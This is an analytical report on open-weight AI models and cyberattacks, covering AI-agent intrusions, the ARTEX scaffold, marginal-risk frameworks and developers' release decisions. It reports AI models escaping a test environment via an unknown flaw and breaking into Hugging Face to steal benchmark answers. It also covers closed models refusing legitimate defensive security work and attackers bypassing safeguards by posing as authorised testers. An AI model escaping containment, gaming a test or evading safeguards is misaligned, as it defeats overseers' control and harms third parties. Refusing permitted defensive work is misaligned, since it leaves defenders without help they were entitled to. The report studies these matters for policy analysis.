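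Many reports of AI-assisted attacks do not identify the model, so they provide little evidence about open-weight models. Investigators more often find traces of the scaffold, which security agencies usually call a framework, than of the model. Several popular scaffolds are open source, but they can run closed models as well as open-weight ones. An attack that uses an open-source scaffold may therefore involve no open-weight model.

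### The attack on Taiwan's government

On August 12, 2026, the Israeli security company Dream reported that a team of AI agents had broken into an Asian government's systems. The Financial Times identified the targets as Taiwanese, according to *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026). The operation lasted about four days, with up to eight agents working at once. The agents compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026).

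News accounts differ on what happened at Taiwan's nuclear safety agency. Lagonsin writes that the attackers moved into it, while Blanchard and Satter write that the attackers scanned it for vulnerabilities, which would be much less serious.

Dream based its account on 1,395 files that the agents produced during the operation. These files are good evidence of what the agents tried to do, but Dream declined to share them with Reuters, so outsiders can't check how much succeeded. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that hackers had attacked government agencies in July using both manual work and AI agents, and said the affected agencies had dealt with the attacks.

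Neither news account names the model. Lagonsin reports that the attackers combined public AI models with open-source agent software, which CyberScoop identifies as Hermes and OpenClaw. TechRadar says the attack used eight open-source AI models, but it may have confused models with agents, since a single model can run all eight agents. A "public" model could also be a closed one that anyone can pay to use.

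The attackers got past the safeguards by describing their work as authorised security testing. A similar cover story often worked on GLM-5.3 in Anthropic's tests, but attackers can try one on any model, so the fact that these attackers needed one suggests only that their model still had some of its safeguards.

CyberScoop reports that the campaign, though described as autonomous, required significant human effort. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, told Reuters that a capable operator must have chosen the target and set the objective. The reported breaches relied on known kinds of weakness, such as predictable passwords, rather than undisclosed flaws, so the attackers could do a lot of damage without the advanced exploit-building skill that ExploitBench measures.

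### Cases that name a model

*Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek and Hermes Agent to Launch Autonomous Cyberattacks* (Eswar, 2026), published ten days after Dream's report, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran DeepSeek through Hermes to look for targets, research vulnerabilities, obtain exploits and attempt attacks. The case is better evidence that attackers use open-weight models than that this use causes damage, because an attempted attack may do no harm.

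In September, Kathir (2026) reported in *Chinese-Speaking Hackers Use Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek AI Agents to Attack Government* on a campaign that used Claude alongside open-weight models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. A list of the models used in an attack doesn't show which ones the attack depended on. The attackers might have managed with Claude alone and used the open-weight models to save money, or they might have needed those models for tasks that Claude refused.

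The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), published on November 13, provides the broadest evidence that names specific models. ARTEX is an open-source scaffold for automated security testing, first released in July. It has no built-in model, so users connect it to one, such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi.

The FBI reports that attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX most often use Chinese models, predominantly DeepSeek's Flash models. It attributes their popularity to a balance of capability and low cost, and to a lack of noticeable safeguards when the user describes the work as security testing. The lack of safeguards is consistent with the tests in which open-weight models attempted technical hacking tasks without refusing. Price can matter more to an attacker than a benchmark score, especially when the targets have simple weaknesses.

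Attackers used ARTEX to steal personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, attackers used it to compromise customers of a cloud backup service and gain access to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. The FBI's finding about DeepSeek applies to attackers' copies of ARTEX as a group, so it does not establish which model the attackers used in either case.

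The finding is also limited because the FBI gives no percentages, and investigators may be more likely to find copies run by careless attackers. Attackers can also use an open-weight model without downloading it. They could pay for DeepSeek through an online service, whose operator could monitor their requests and close their account. To judge how much the published weights contributed, investigators would need to know which model was used and where it ran.

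### What the official warnings cover

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as explaining that attackers combine hacking scaffolds with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models hosted on someone else's computers, including closed models. The NCSC did not say how many attacks involved open models and how many involved resellers, so its statement is evidence that open-weight models contributed to the rise, but not that they caused most of it.

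*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold inside a network from which they could continue. But the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses the attacks exploited, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

It also found that the scaffolds are noisy and therefore easy to detect. This drawback would not lower a model's score on "The Last Ones". The FBI adds that detection may not help much if defenders respond slowly, because some attackers using ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

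The FBI's second warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), was issued on December 5 and covers campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. A Trump administration order requires the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026), so it does not mean that the attackers had unusually powerful models.

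The warning lists signs of an ARTEX attack, such as bursts of network traffic and the tool's name in files. These can help a victim recognise the scaffold, but it can run many different models. Skinner adds that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal, state and local bodies. IBM found that attackers used AI in one in four malicious data breaches, 56% more than the year before. Both reports are evidence about AI in general, not open-weight models specifically.

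*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) links to a Wall Street Journal report that connects ARTEX to hacks in Japan. Data breach reports to a national regulator can show whether break-ins became more common in a given month, but victims can report a breach without knowing whether the attacker used AI. Attributing even a sharp rise in Japan's reports for October 2026 to open-weight models would therefore require separate evidence about the models used.

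### A breach investigated with GLM-5.2

The best-documented defensive use of an open-weight model comes from Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. In July 2026, the company found that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems and accessed some internal datasets and credentials. Its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the agent had done, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

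Hugging Face first tried closed models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) attributes this to the providers' inability to distinguish launching an attack from responding to one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The company says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that keeping it in-house meant no attacker data or stolen credentials left the company.

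The case shows that GLM-5.2 was useful for this investigation, but not that a closed model without the safeguards would have done worse. Hugging Face did not name the closed models it tried, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. The company also has a commercial interest in the result. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, notes that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has built the business around open models and opposes restricting them on safety grounds.

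OpenAI, which sells closed models, confirmed that Hugging Face had begun its investigation with open-source models. It then accepted Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use OpenAI's cyber capabilities. If Hugging Face had been approved before the attack, it might have avoided the refusals, but the data would still have left its own computers. Hugging Face recommends that defenders have a capable local model ready before an incident, and says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

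Hugging Face did not know at first whether the model that attacked it was a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open-weight model. On July 21, five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym with reduced refusals. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

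Nobody had ordered an attack on Hugging Face, although Delangue had told Fortune that his company probably caught the attack before the people behind it became involved. The company had a detailed record of the agent's actions but could not identify the model or the reason for the attack. OpenAI could identify both because the models were running on its systems.

### Why counts of known cases mislead

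If someone had run a downloaded model on private hardware to attack Hugging Face, no developer would have had a record of it. Who can identify the model depends on how the attacker gets access to it:

| How the attacker uses the model | Who could have a record of the requests |
|---|---|
| A closed model through the attacker's own account | The developer |
| A closed model through a reseller | The developer and the reseller |
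| An open-weight model through an online service | The company running the service |
| An open-weight model on hardware the attacker controls | The attacker |

A reseller can hide a customer's identity from the developer of a closed model, but the customer's requests still pass through the developer's systems. The developer can use records of these requests to find misuse and publish reports about it. Anthropic has done this, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya has analysed Anthropic's first year of threat intelligence and advised companies on how to respond.

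Investigators often learn about private operations through the attackers' mistakes. The security company VULONE found a server that an operator had left exposed to the internet. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes 66 AI-driven operations in 16 days, which reached 48 systems. Leaked conversations with an AI agent helped Trend Micro trace break-ins at six Mexican government bodies between December 27, 2025 and January 4, 2026. Attackers who keep their data private might never appear in these reports.

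The number of known cases for each kind of model is

known cases = attacks with that kind of model × share in which someone identifies and reports the model

Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 attacks with closed models and 1,000 with locally run open-weight models. If investigators identify and report the model in 20% of the first group and 1% of the second, the public record will contain 200 closed-model cases and 10 open-weight ones. That is a 20-fold difference in reported cases, even though attackers used both kinds of model equally often.

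These percentages are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Some collections of cases may also be biased in the opposite direction. For example, developers of closed models can keep cases private, and a study of exposed ARTEX copies could overrepresent whatever models careless attackers prefer. The FBI's finding is good evidence that attackers use DeepSeek models, but it can't show what share of all AI-assisted attacks involve open-weight models.

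### Did GLM-5.3 cause the rise?

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August 2026, and the NCSC says the rise in attacks began in September. The model's hacking skill and weak safeguards make it reasonable to suspect that the release contributed to the rise.

However, ARTEX appeared only about a month earlier. The FBI dates its malicious use to August or earlier, and attackers had used other scaffolds against Taiwan in July. A tool that automates most of an intrusion could have increased attacks in September even if Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3. The popularity of DeepSeek's Flash models among ARTEX attackers also suggests that many of them did not need GLM-5.3.

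The kinds of attack do not point to GLM-5.3 either. The model stood out in tests for its ability to build exploits, including from fixes that had not yet reached users. If attackers were using that skill heavily, investigators should have found many more attacks on recently fixed or previously unknown flaws, but the NCSC found familiar weaknesses. GLM-5.3 could still have helped attackers find and exploit these weaknesses faster, but cheaper models could have done this too.

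The date of the rise in AI-assisted attacks is uncertain. On November 3, British officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the rise and dated it from September. Both statements can be true, since attackers can exploit old weaknesses more often without using the newly discovered ones. But the NCSC may have recognised earlier incidents as AI-assisted only after it learned what to look for.

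Publicity about ARTEX makes this harder to settle. Its developer withdrew it on October 8, but copies continued to spread. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels up to November 24, of which 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after the withdrawal. This suggests that much of ARTEX's growth came at least five weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and security testers, so the count does not measure the number of attackers.

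A few people can also produce a large increase in incidents. One operator carried out all 66 operations that VULONE found. *BOSSAI*, from the security company Acronis, describes another operator who used 12 agents to target organisations in 11 countries. A rise in attacks might therefore reflect a handful of attackers adopting better scaffolds rather than many new people starting to hack.

The share of attacks that use GLM-5.3 would put a limit on its direct contribution. Suppose that attacks increase by a factor g and that GLM-5.3 is involved in a share s of the new total. The largest share of the increase that those attacks could explain is

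maximum share of the increase = s × g / (g − 1)

If attacks doubled and GLM-5.3 was involved in 10% of the new total, it could directly account for at most 20% of the increase. Its contribution would be smaller if some of those attackers would otherwise have used DeepSeek or paid for a closed model. This limit excludes indirect effects, such as someone using GLM-5.3 to write an attack tool that others then run without it.

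No published figure gives s. To estimate it, investigators would need to identify the model, scaffold and date in a representative sample of attacks from before and after the release, using the same definition of an AI-assisted attack throughout. Recovered working files would be especially useful if they showed an attacker switching from another model to GLM-5.3 while keeping the same scaffold, because investigators could then compare how many targets the attacker broke into before and after the switch.

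Later releases offer another way to test whether more capable weights drive attacks. If they do, new incidents should increasingly involve Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on November 4, when ARTEX was already widespread. Attackers who switch to it should also succeed more often than those who keep their old model.

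## Whether open release adds risk, and how developers have decided

Investigators can't yet say how much of the rise in AI-assisted attacks came from any particular model. Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone has used it in an attack, and they can't withdraw the weights if they turn out to be wrong. People who disagree about these decisions often measure the risk against different alternatives. Some compare a new model with the open-weight models attackers already have, while others compare it with the same model offered only through an interface, so they reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

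### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to make these comparisons explicit. The 25 authors included academics from Princeton and Stanford, as well as staff of Meta and Hugging Face, which both had an interest in open release. They measure marginal risk against a reference point, or baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

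Their method has six steps, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security:

1. Name the threat, including how the misuse would work, who would attempt it and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
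5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to any new risk, including by using open models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions behind the result.

An analyst who ignores the existing risk may blame a model for information that anyone can find with a search engine, and ignoring new defences may lead them to treat a temporary danger as permanent. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from hacking to voice-cloning scams, and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. They concluded that those six did not by themselves demonstrate an added risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

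They also considered a cyber example, the automated search for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program many unusual inputs until it crashes. Defenders could use the same tools, and many companies paid outsiders to report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with an open model, so they judged the marginal risk low. They assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools, and better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

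Both assumptions look much weaker in 2026. GLM-5.3 has turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before users could install the fixes, and the FBI has found attackers running DeepSeek models. The low rating from February 2024 is therefore out of date, but the six steps are still a sensible way to produce a new one.

Even a complete analysis would not be enough to decide whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues note that their framework provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of releasing the model or the downsides of withholding it. The framework also covers only the kinds of misuse that someone has thought of.

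### A new model that only matches GLM-5.3

Suppose that a developer is about to publish a new model that builds exploits exactly as well as GLM-5.3.

An evaluation needs to specify the attacker and their goal, because a state agency and a lone novice would gain different things from the model. One example is a small criminal group that wants to turn newly published fixes into attacks on companies that are slow to update.

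This group already faces few obstacles. It can download GLM-5.3, including copies that other people have stripped of refusals. De Gregorio also describes a criminal market that sells ready-made phishing kits and ransomware platforms, so the group can buy much of what it needs without using AI. The existing defences (prompt software updates, browsers' layers of protection, and staff who watch networks for intruders) work the same way whichever model wrote the exploit.

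The evidence of marginal risk seems simple, because the two models have the same score. But they may have earned it on different flaws. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. If the new model also succeeds on seven, the number of extra flaws that an attacker with both models could exploit is

extra flaws = 7 − flaws that both models can exploit

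The new model could add anywhere from zero to seven flaws to those GLM-5.3 found. If the two sets of flaws were unrelated, they would share only about one (7 × 7 / 41 ≈ 1.2), and the new model would add almost six. The real overlap is probably much larger, because some flaws are easier than others for any model. To measure it, evaluators would have to publish the result for each flaw. They should also give GLM-5.3 a second try at each one, since an attacker without the new model could run the old one again.

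Two models with the same score can also differ in how easy they are to use. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their study of gpt-oss treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk, though the ease of running or retraining a model might matter too. The popularity of DeepSeek's cheap Flash models with attackers suggests that price matters. If the new model scored no higher than GLM-5.3 but cost a tenth as much to run, or ran on an ordinary computer, it could draw many more people into this kind of crime.

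Defenders could keep fixes private until release and run the new model on their own code. They can already keep fixes private and run GLM-5.3 on their code, so the new release would not help them much either. The main uncertainty is how other people will modify the model later. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score with further training, and a new model that ties with GLM-5.3 today might have more room to improve.

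If the new model costs about as much to run as GLM-5.3 and responds similarly to retraining, publishing it adds little to the group's options, because GLM-5.3 is already public.

### Choosing the baseline

The answer depends on which tools the analyst assumes the criminals would otherwise have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group could complete one of the 41 exploits with ordinary tools, three with a closed model whose safeguards usually block the group's requests, and seven with GLM-5.3. A new model that also let the group complete seven would add six exploits compared with ordinary tools, four compared with the closed model, and none compared with GLM-5.3.

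A developer deciding alone has good reason to compare its model with existing open-weight models, because nobody can remove those from circulation. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because a developer has few meaningful ways to intervene after publishing the weights. But if nobody can correct a mistake after release, one could equally argue that the model's total danger deserves more attention, whatever else people can download.

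Developers deciding whether to publish a new model's weights or offer it through an interface should compare it with a closed model. Closed models are more capable, but their safeguards and monitoring keep some of that capability from attackers. How much they keep back has to be measured, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. A request to find vulnerabilities can be legitimate, so a developer may fail to recognise misuse even when it can read every message. Attackers have also reached closed models through resellers. In OpenAI's own hacking tests in 2025, the production version of the closed model o3 refused only 0.7% of the time, so its refusals would hardly have slowed an attacker with an account.

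An attacker who uses a hosted model still risks being monitored by its developer. The security researcher Joshua Saxe emphasizes privacy for this reason in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argues that most of the criminal economy does not depend on any single difficult task, but that private AI agents could help with many tasks at once, and one person could manage teams of them through the stages of an intrusion. If he is right, testing a model's ability to build exploits misses much of the help that a downloaded model gives criminals. They could accept a weaker model if nobody monitors it.

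Measuring what AI as a whole has changed requires a comparison with what people can do using ordinary tools. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the bugs that advanced models find. But this applies to skilled people with time to spare. Someone with little training may be unable to find a bug that an expert could find in a month, while a model might find it for them overnight. The article also mentions that the security firm Aisle claims to outperform Mythos in several tests, but Aisle uses AI agents too, so its results can't show what people achieve without AI. Only an uplift trial could show that, and the one trial with an open-weight model used Llama 3.

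Developers should measure the benefits and risks of a release against the same baseline. A developer might say that its model adds no danger because GLM-5.3 is already public, then count private hosting and free access for small security teams as benefits, even though GLM-5.3 already offers both. Compared with GLM-5.3, a model that only matches it adds little benefit and little risk.

### Small steps that add up

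A rule based only on marginal risk can approve each release in a series even when the total increase in risk is dangerous. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and write that developers should also consider absolute risk, in case successive releases push open-weight models to high or critical levels "even without any clear step change improvements".

Suppose that developers may publish any model that scores at most d points higher than the best existing open-weight model. After n releases, the highest permitted score is

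highest score = starting score + n × d

Because the limit rises with every release, the rule blocks large jumps but not gradual progress. Z.ai's published ExploitBench results are 24.4% for GLM-5.2, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 54.4% for GLM-5.3. With d set at 10 points, Kimi K3 would have passed and GLM-5.3 would have failed by a wide margin. But three successive models, each scoring 10 points higher than the last, could have gone from GLM-5.2's score to GLM-5.3's without breaking the rule.

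A similar problem arises when two companies each have a powerful model ready to release at the same time. Each can argue that its own release adds no risk because the other will publish anyway. Both may be right, and the two releases together may still add a great deal of risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that developers may need to coordinate, and that their framework can be used to identify such cases but not to bring about coordination.

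Defenders of the marginal approach can reasonably reply that blocking the tenth model in a series does nothing about the nine already in circulation and deprives honest users of whatever the tenth does better. The harm from a series of releases may also be smaller than the rising scores suggest, because defences change between releases. Mozilla has fixed the unpublished flaw that GLM-5.3 used against recent versions of Firefox, so a later model would need another flaw. This reply holds only while companies install updates as fast as models improve. If they fall behind, the harm may grow faster than the scores.

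An absolute limit avoids the accumulation problem because it doesn't move as more models approach it. OpenAI has such a limit in its "High" category and considered it alongside marginal risk when it released gpt-oss. Another option is to fix the baseline at a particular date. GLM-5.3 was 30 points ahead, rather than 22, when measured against the open-weight models of June 2026.

But absolute limits have their own weakness, because they reduce risk mainly by holding back the first model to cross them. Once GLM-5.3 was public, withholding a model that scored 45% would have protected hardly anyone from exploit building, even if the limit had been 40%. The release decision therefore matters much more for the first developer whose model crosses the limit than for later ones. Wallace and colleagues also expected the limit to become harder to maintain, because even small open models might reach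 "High" if progress continued at the same pace.

### The case for holding weights back

A developer can still publish a harmless model it has kept private, but it can't undo the release of a dangerous one. UK AISI, which also lists the benefits of open weights, says that releasing a highly cyber-capable model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Developers who are unsure therefore have a reason to wait, as long as they will learn something by waiting.

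Attackers can also use a new model on the day of its release and lose little if it fails, while defenders need time to test and install fixes. A tool that helps both sides equally could therefore favour attackers at first, even if defenders gain more in the end.

Anthropic applies this reasoning to GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the model's lax safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". They compared those safeguards with Claude's, so their comparison is mainly with closed models. The conclusion also holds against the open-weight baseline, since GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench and completed exploits that Kimi K3 could not. The same conclusion would be much harder to defend for a model that only matched GLM-5.3.

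The argument is less convincing when it assumes that people would otherwise have no access to such models. Other developers were only months behind Anthropic, and some of them publish their weights. A June 2026 column in Lawfare calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It advises governments to plan for everyone having a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desktop computer, and to put more effort into securing their own systems than into guardrails and export bans.

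### The case for publishing them

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, says the real cyber risk is an "asymmetry of power, capabilities and ressources [sic] between attackers and defenders". He wants to strengthen defenders with both open models and commercial interfaces. Anthropic shares his premise, since it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders to put them ahead of attackers. They differ over who should count as a defender. A selection programme can cover the makers of critical software, but it will never reach every hospital, school and volunteer open-source maintainer.

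Z.ai makes the same case for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that the company wants open-source developers and smaller security teams to have access to advanced defensive tools, rather than have a few companies with closed models control those tools.

Closed models can also fail the defenders who do have access. Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2 after commercial models refused to help them investigate a break-in. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's security requests, including one to scan the team's own software, OpenWorker. These cases are evidence against particular safeguards more than against closed models in general, because better screening or a registration scheme might have prevented the refusals. But defenders can't wait for a developer to improve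 its safeguards during an incident.

Some arguments for openness have little to do with security. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change considers preventing "mass concentration of power" the clearest one, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues also argue that dependence on a few models is a security problem, since one weakness could affect many products. These benefits don't reduce the risk of an attack, but release decisions have to account for them.

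In early October 2026, Nathan Lambert wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought cyber incidents would have increased, but only as an acceleration of existing trends. As evidence, he pointed to GLM-5.3, a comparable model whose weights had been public for over a month with little visible effect. He contrasted this with podcast host Rob Wiblin's warning in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

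Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsiders his earlier argument after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people began to call "Black October". He largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it, and writes that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive change in how the industry handles software. He also notes that an exploit is only one step in an attack.

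The later evidence fits Lambert's prediction of an acceleration fairly well. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, though they exploited familiar weaknesses. His comparison of GLM-5.3 to an April leak is weaker. By the time Z.ai published its weights, Project Glasswing's participants had been using Mythos Preview to look for flaws for nearly five months. Criminals with the same model in April would have attacked systems that nobody had yet checked this way. The mild aftermath of GLM-5.3's release could mean that such models are less dangerous than people feared, or that the defenders' head start worked.

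Most participants in this dispute have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, Hugging Face depends on open ones, and Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang wants more open American models, sells the chips that run both. A July 2026 column in Lawfare repeats an Axios source's claim that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies lobby the Trump administration to ban open-weight models. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, another DeepLearning.AI letter, accuses closed developers of stepping up this lobbying because open models have almost caught up. These financial interests don't make an argument false, but they are a reason to check the measurements, as others have done for GLM-5.3.

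### What a delay is worth

People who favour release often say that secrecy only delays the spread of a capability. This is probably true, but it doesn't by itself favour release. Suppose that keeping a model private delays public access by L months, until another developer publishes something equal. If public access would cause h of harm and b of benefit each month, then

harm avoided = h × L

benefit lost = b × L

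A shorter delay reduces both by the same proportion, so withholding is worthwhile if h is greater than b, however long the delay lasts.

This changes if defenders fix flaws during the delay, because the model then does less harm on arrival than it would have done earlier. UK AISI emphasises this effect when it describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as a preparation window. Suppose defenders with early access to a model find and fix 20% of the remaining flaws it could exploit each month. After half a month, 89% of the flaws would remain, and after five months, 33%. A long delay could therefore do far more good than a short one, provided defenders have the model and work quickly. If neither is true, h stays the same and the delay only postpones the harm.

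Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, made this case to companies in *The Defender's Window*, a blog post he shared on August 17, 2026, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. He predicts that an open-weight model due at the end of August will probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He doesn't name the model, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reports that his post links to GLM-5.3. Brockman treats the release as settled and doesn't ask Z.ai to keep the weights private. He recommends ten steps to companies, such as letting an AI agent examine their most exposed systems and work through known vulnerabilities.

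Brockman gives the example of his own website, where ChatGPT found 13 issues in about 15 minutes, many of them probably harmless on their own, and fixed them over the next hour. He expects AI to favour defenders in the long run, because models can learn to write much safer code and to prove mathematically that a program is secure. The example is encouraging for small sites, but a hospital could not let an agent change its systems in an afternoon. Brockman recommends OpenAI's products throughout, though he says that competitors' tools would work too.

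*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends "selective openness", a position between general openness and general restriction, together with technical, legal and institutional changes to make it safer. UK AISI similarly says that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several measures could meaningfully reduce the risk. Developers therefore have options besides publishing or withholding a model. They can delay releasing the weights, give some users early access, or publish a weaker model and keep the strongest one private, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

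### Three release decisions

OpenAI, Moonshot and Z.ai each allowed some testing before publishing weights, but they differed in what they tested and what they said about it.

| | gpt-oss | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights published | August 2025 | July 2026 | August 2026 |
| Main check before release | OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible | The British and American institutes tested its hacking skill | Z.ai and selected partners tested it for two weeks |
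| Skill at the time | Below the closed model o3 | Best open-weight model, but no complete exploits on ExploitBench | Complete exploits on ExploitBench |
| Result that would have stopped release | A "High" rating, with no public score attached | None known | None known |

OpenAI came closest to naming a result that would have stopped a release. It relied on the finding that the retrained gpt-oss scored no better than o3, which it had rated well below the "High" level for hacking. But it also weighed other evidence and published no threshold score for "High", so outsiders can't tell what results would have led it to withhold the model.

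The argument also depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly. A year later, after the company's newer models had broken into Hugging Face, Brockman wrote that OpenAI had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". His admission was not about o3, but it shows that a developer can misjudge a model even with full access to it. The Next Web reports that in late July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for such assessments and divided its work among other teams.

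OpenAI had reasons to release gpt-oss that hacking tests don't measure. Its *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) presents gpt-oss as a way to keep AI from being "concentrated in the hands of the few" and to help allied countries build on American technology. The company weighed these benefits against the risk of releasing a model that it thought added little to what people already had.

Kimi K3's check was the most independent, but the two institutes published their results only four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, which left little time for anyone to act on them. Moonshot is not known to have said which results would have made it change its plan. It said that Kimi K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", and the institutes' assessment confirmed this.

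The assessment's evidence on marginal risk was mixed. Kimi K3 outscored GLM-5.2 at both exploit building and network attacks, so it extended what people could do with downloaded weights. But it completed no exploits on ExploitBench, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites as a sign that the alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. For exploit building, that was a reasonable reading in July, but it no longer held about five weeks later.

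Z.ai had more to explain, because it had announced that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. KrASIA reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks and, during that time, limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI called this, to the best of their knowledge, the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified a delayed release on safety grounds. Concordia AI later wrote a risk management framework with Z.ai, so it is not a neutral observer.

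Most of the safeguards Z.ai added protected only its online service, and the refusals that came with the weights were easy to bypass. The partners' two-week head start was also short compared with the months that Project Glasswing's participants had. Z.ai gave the approximate length of the delay when it announced the model, before the tests were complete, which suggests that it expected to release the weights regardless of the results. It had a strong commercial reason to release them, since its shares had risen more than 2,000% between January and late June as GLM-5.2 attracted attention.

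Z.ai did publish useful information, including scores lower than those of the best closed models. On ExploitBench, it reported 54.4%, against 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5 and 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. noze notes that the model card also describes how Z.ai ran its cyber tests, with Anthropic's Claude Code as the scaffold, the highest reasoning setting and no web tools. Others can use these details to repeat the tests, but not to work out what Z.ai would have considered too dangerous to publish.

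If Moonshot and Z.ai had agreed in advance to withhold any model that achieved arbitrary code execution on an ExploitBench flaw, they could have released Kimi K3 but not GLM-5.3. That may not be the right rule, since one success on one benchmark is a low bar for withholding a model, and the rule could tempt developers to test less thoroughly. But it would have forced the companies to explain any exception. In practice, the least capable of the three models went through the most demanding published test of what an attacker could turn it into.

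### What the rules require

The European Union has the most detailed requirements. Its AI Act exempts developers of some open models from certain paperwork, but not if the model poses systemic risk, which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of those models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and must assess and reduce the risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Its signatories must assess risks that include cyber attacks, and decide beforehand what level of risk they would accept, a question that Moonshot and Z.ai left open. The law does not forbid publishing the weights of a powerful model.

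The United States relies on voluntary cooperation. Developers can give CAISI early access to a model, and CAISI can test any model whose weights are public, but developers do not need its approval to publish the weights.

China is considering more direct control. In July 2026, policy analysts warned that a regulatory change might come soon as models such as GLM-5.2 approached the best closed ones (Shen, 2026, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). On October 16, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models and agents. AsiaOne reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Depending on the final list, a Chinese developer might have to get permission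 before publishing a powerful model's weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, less than three weeks after the draft appeared.
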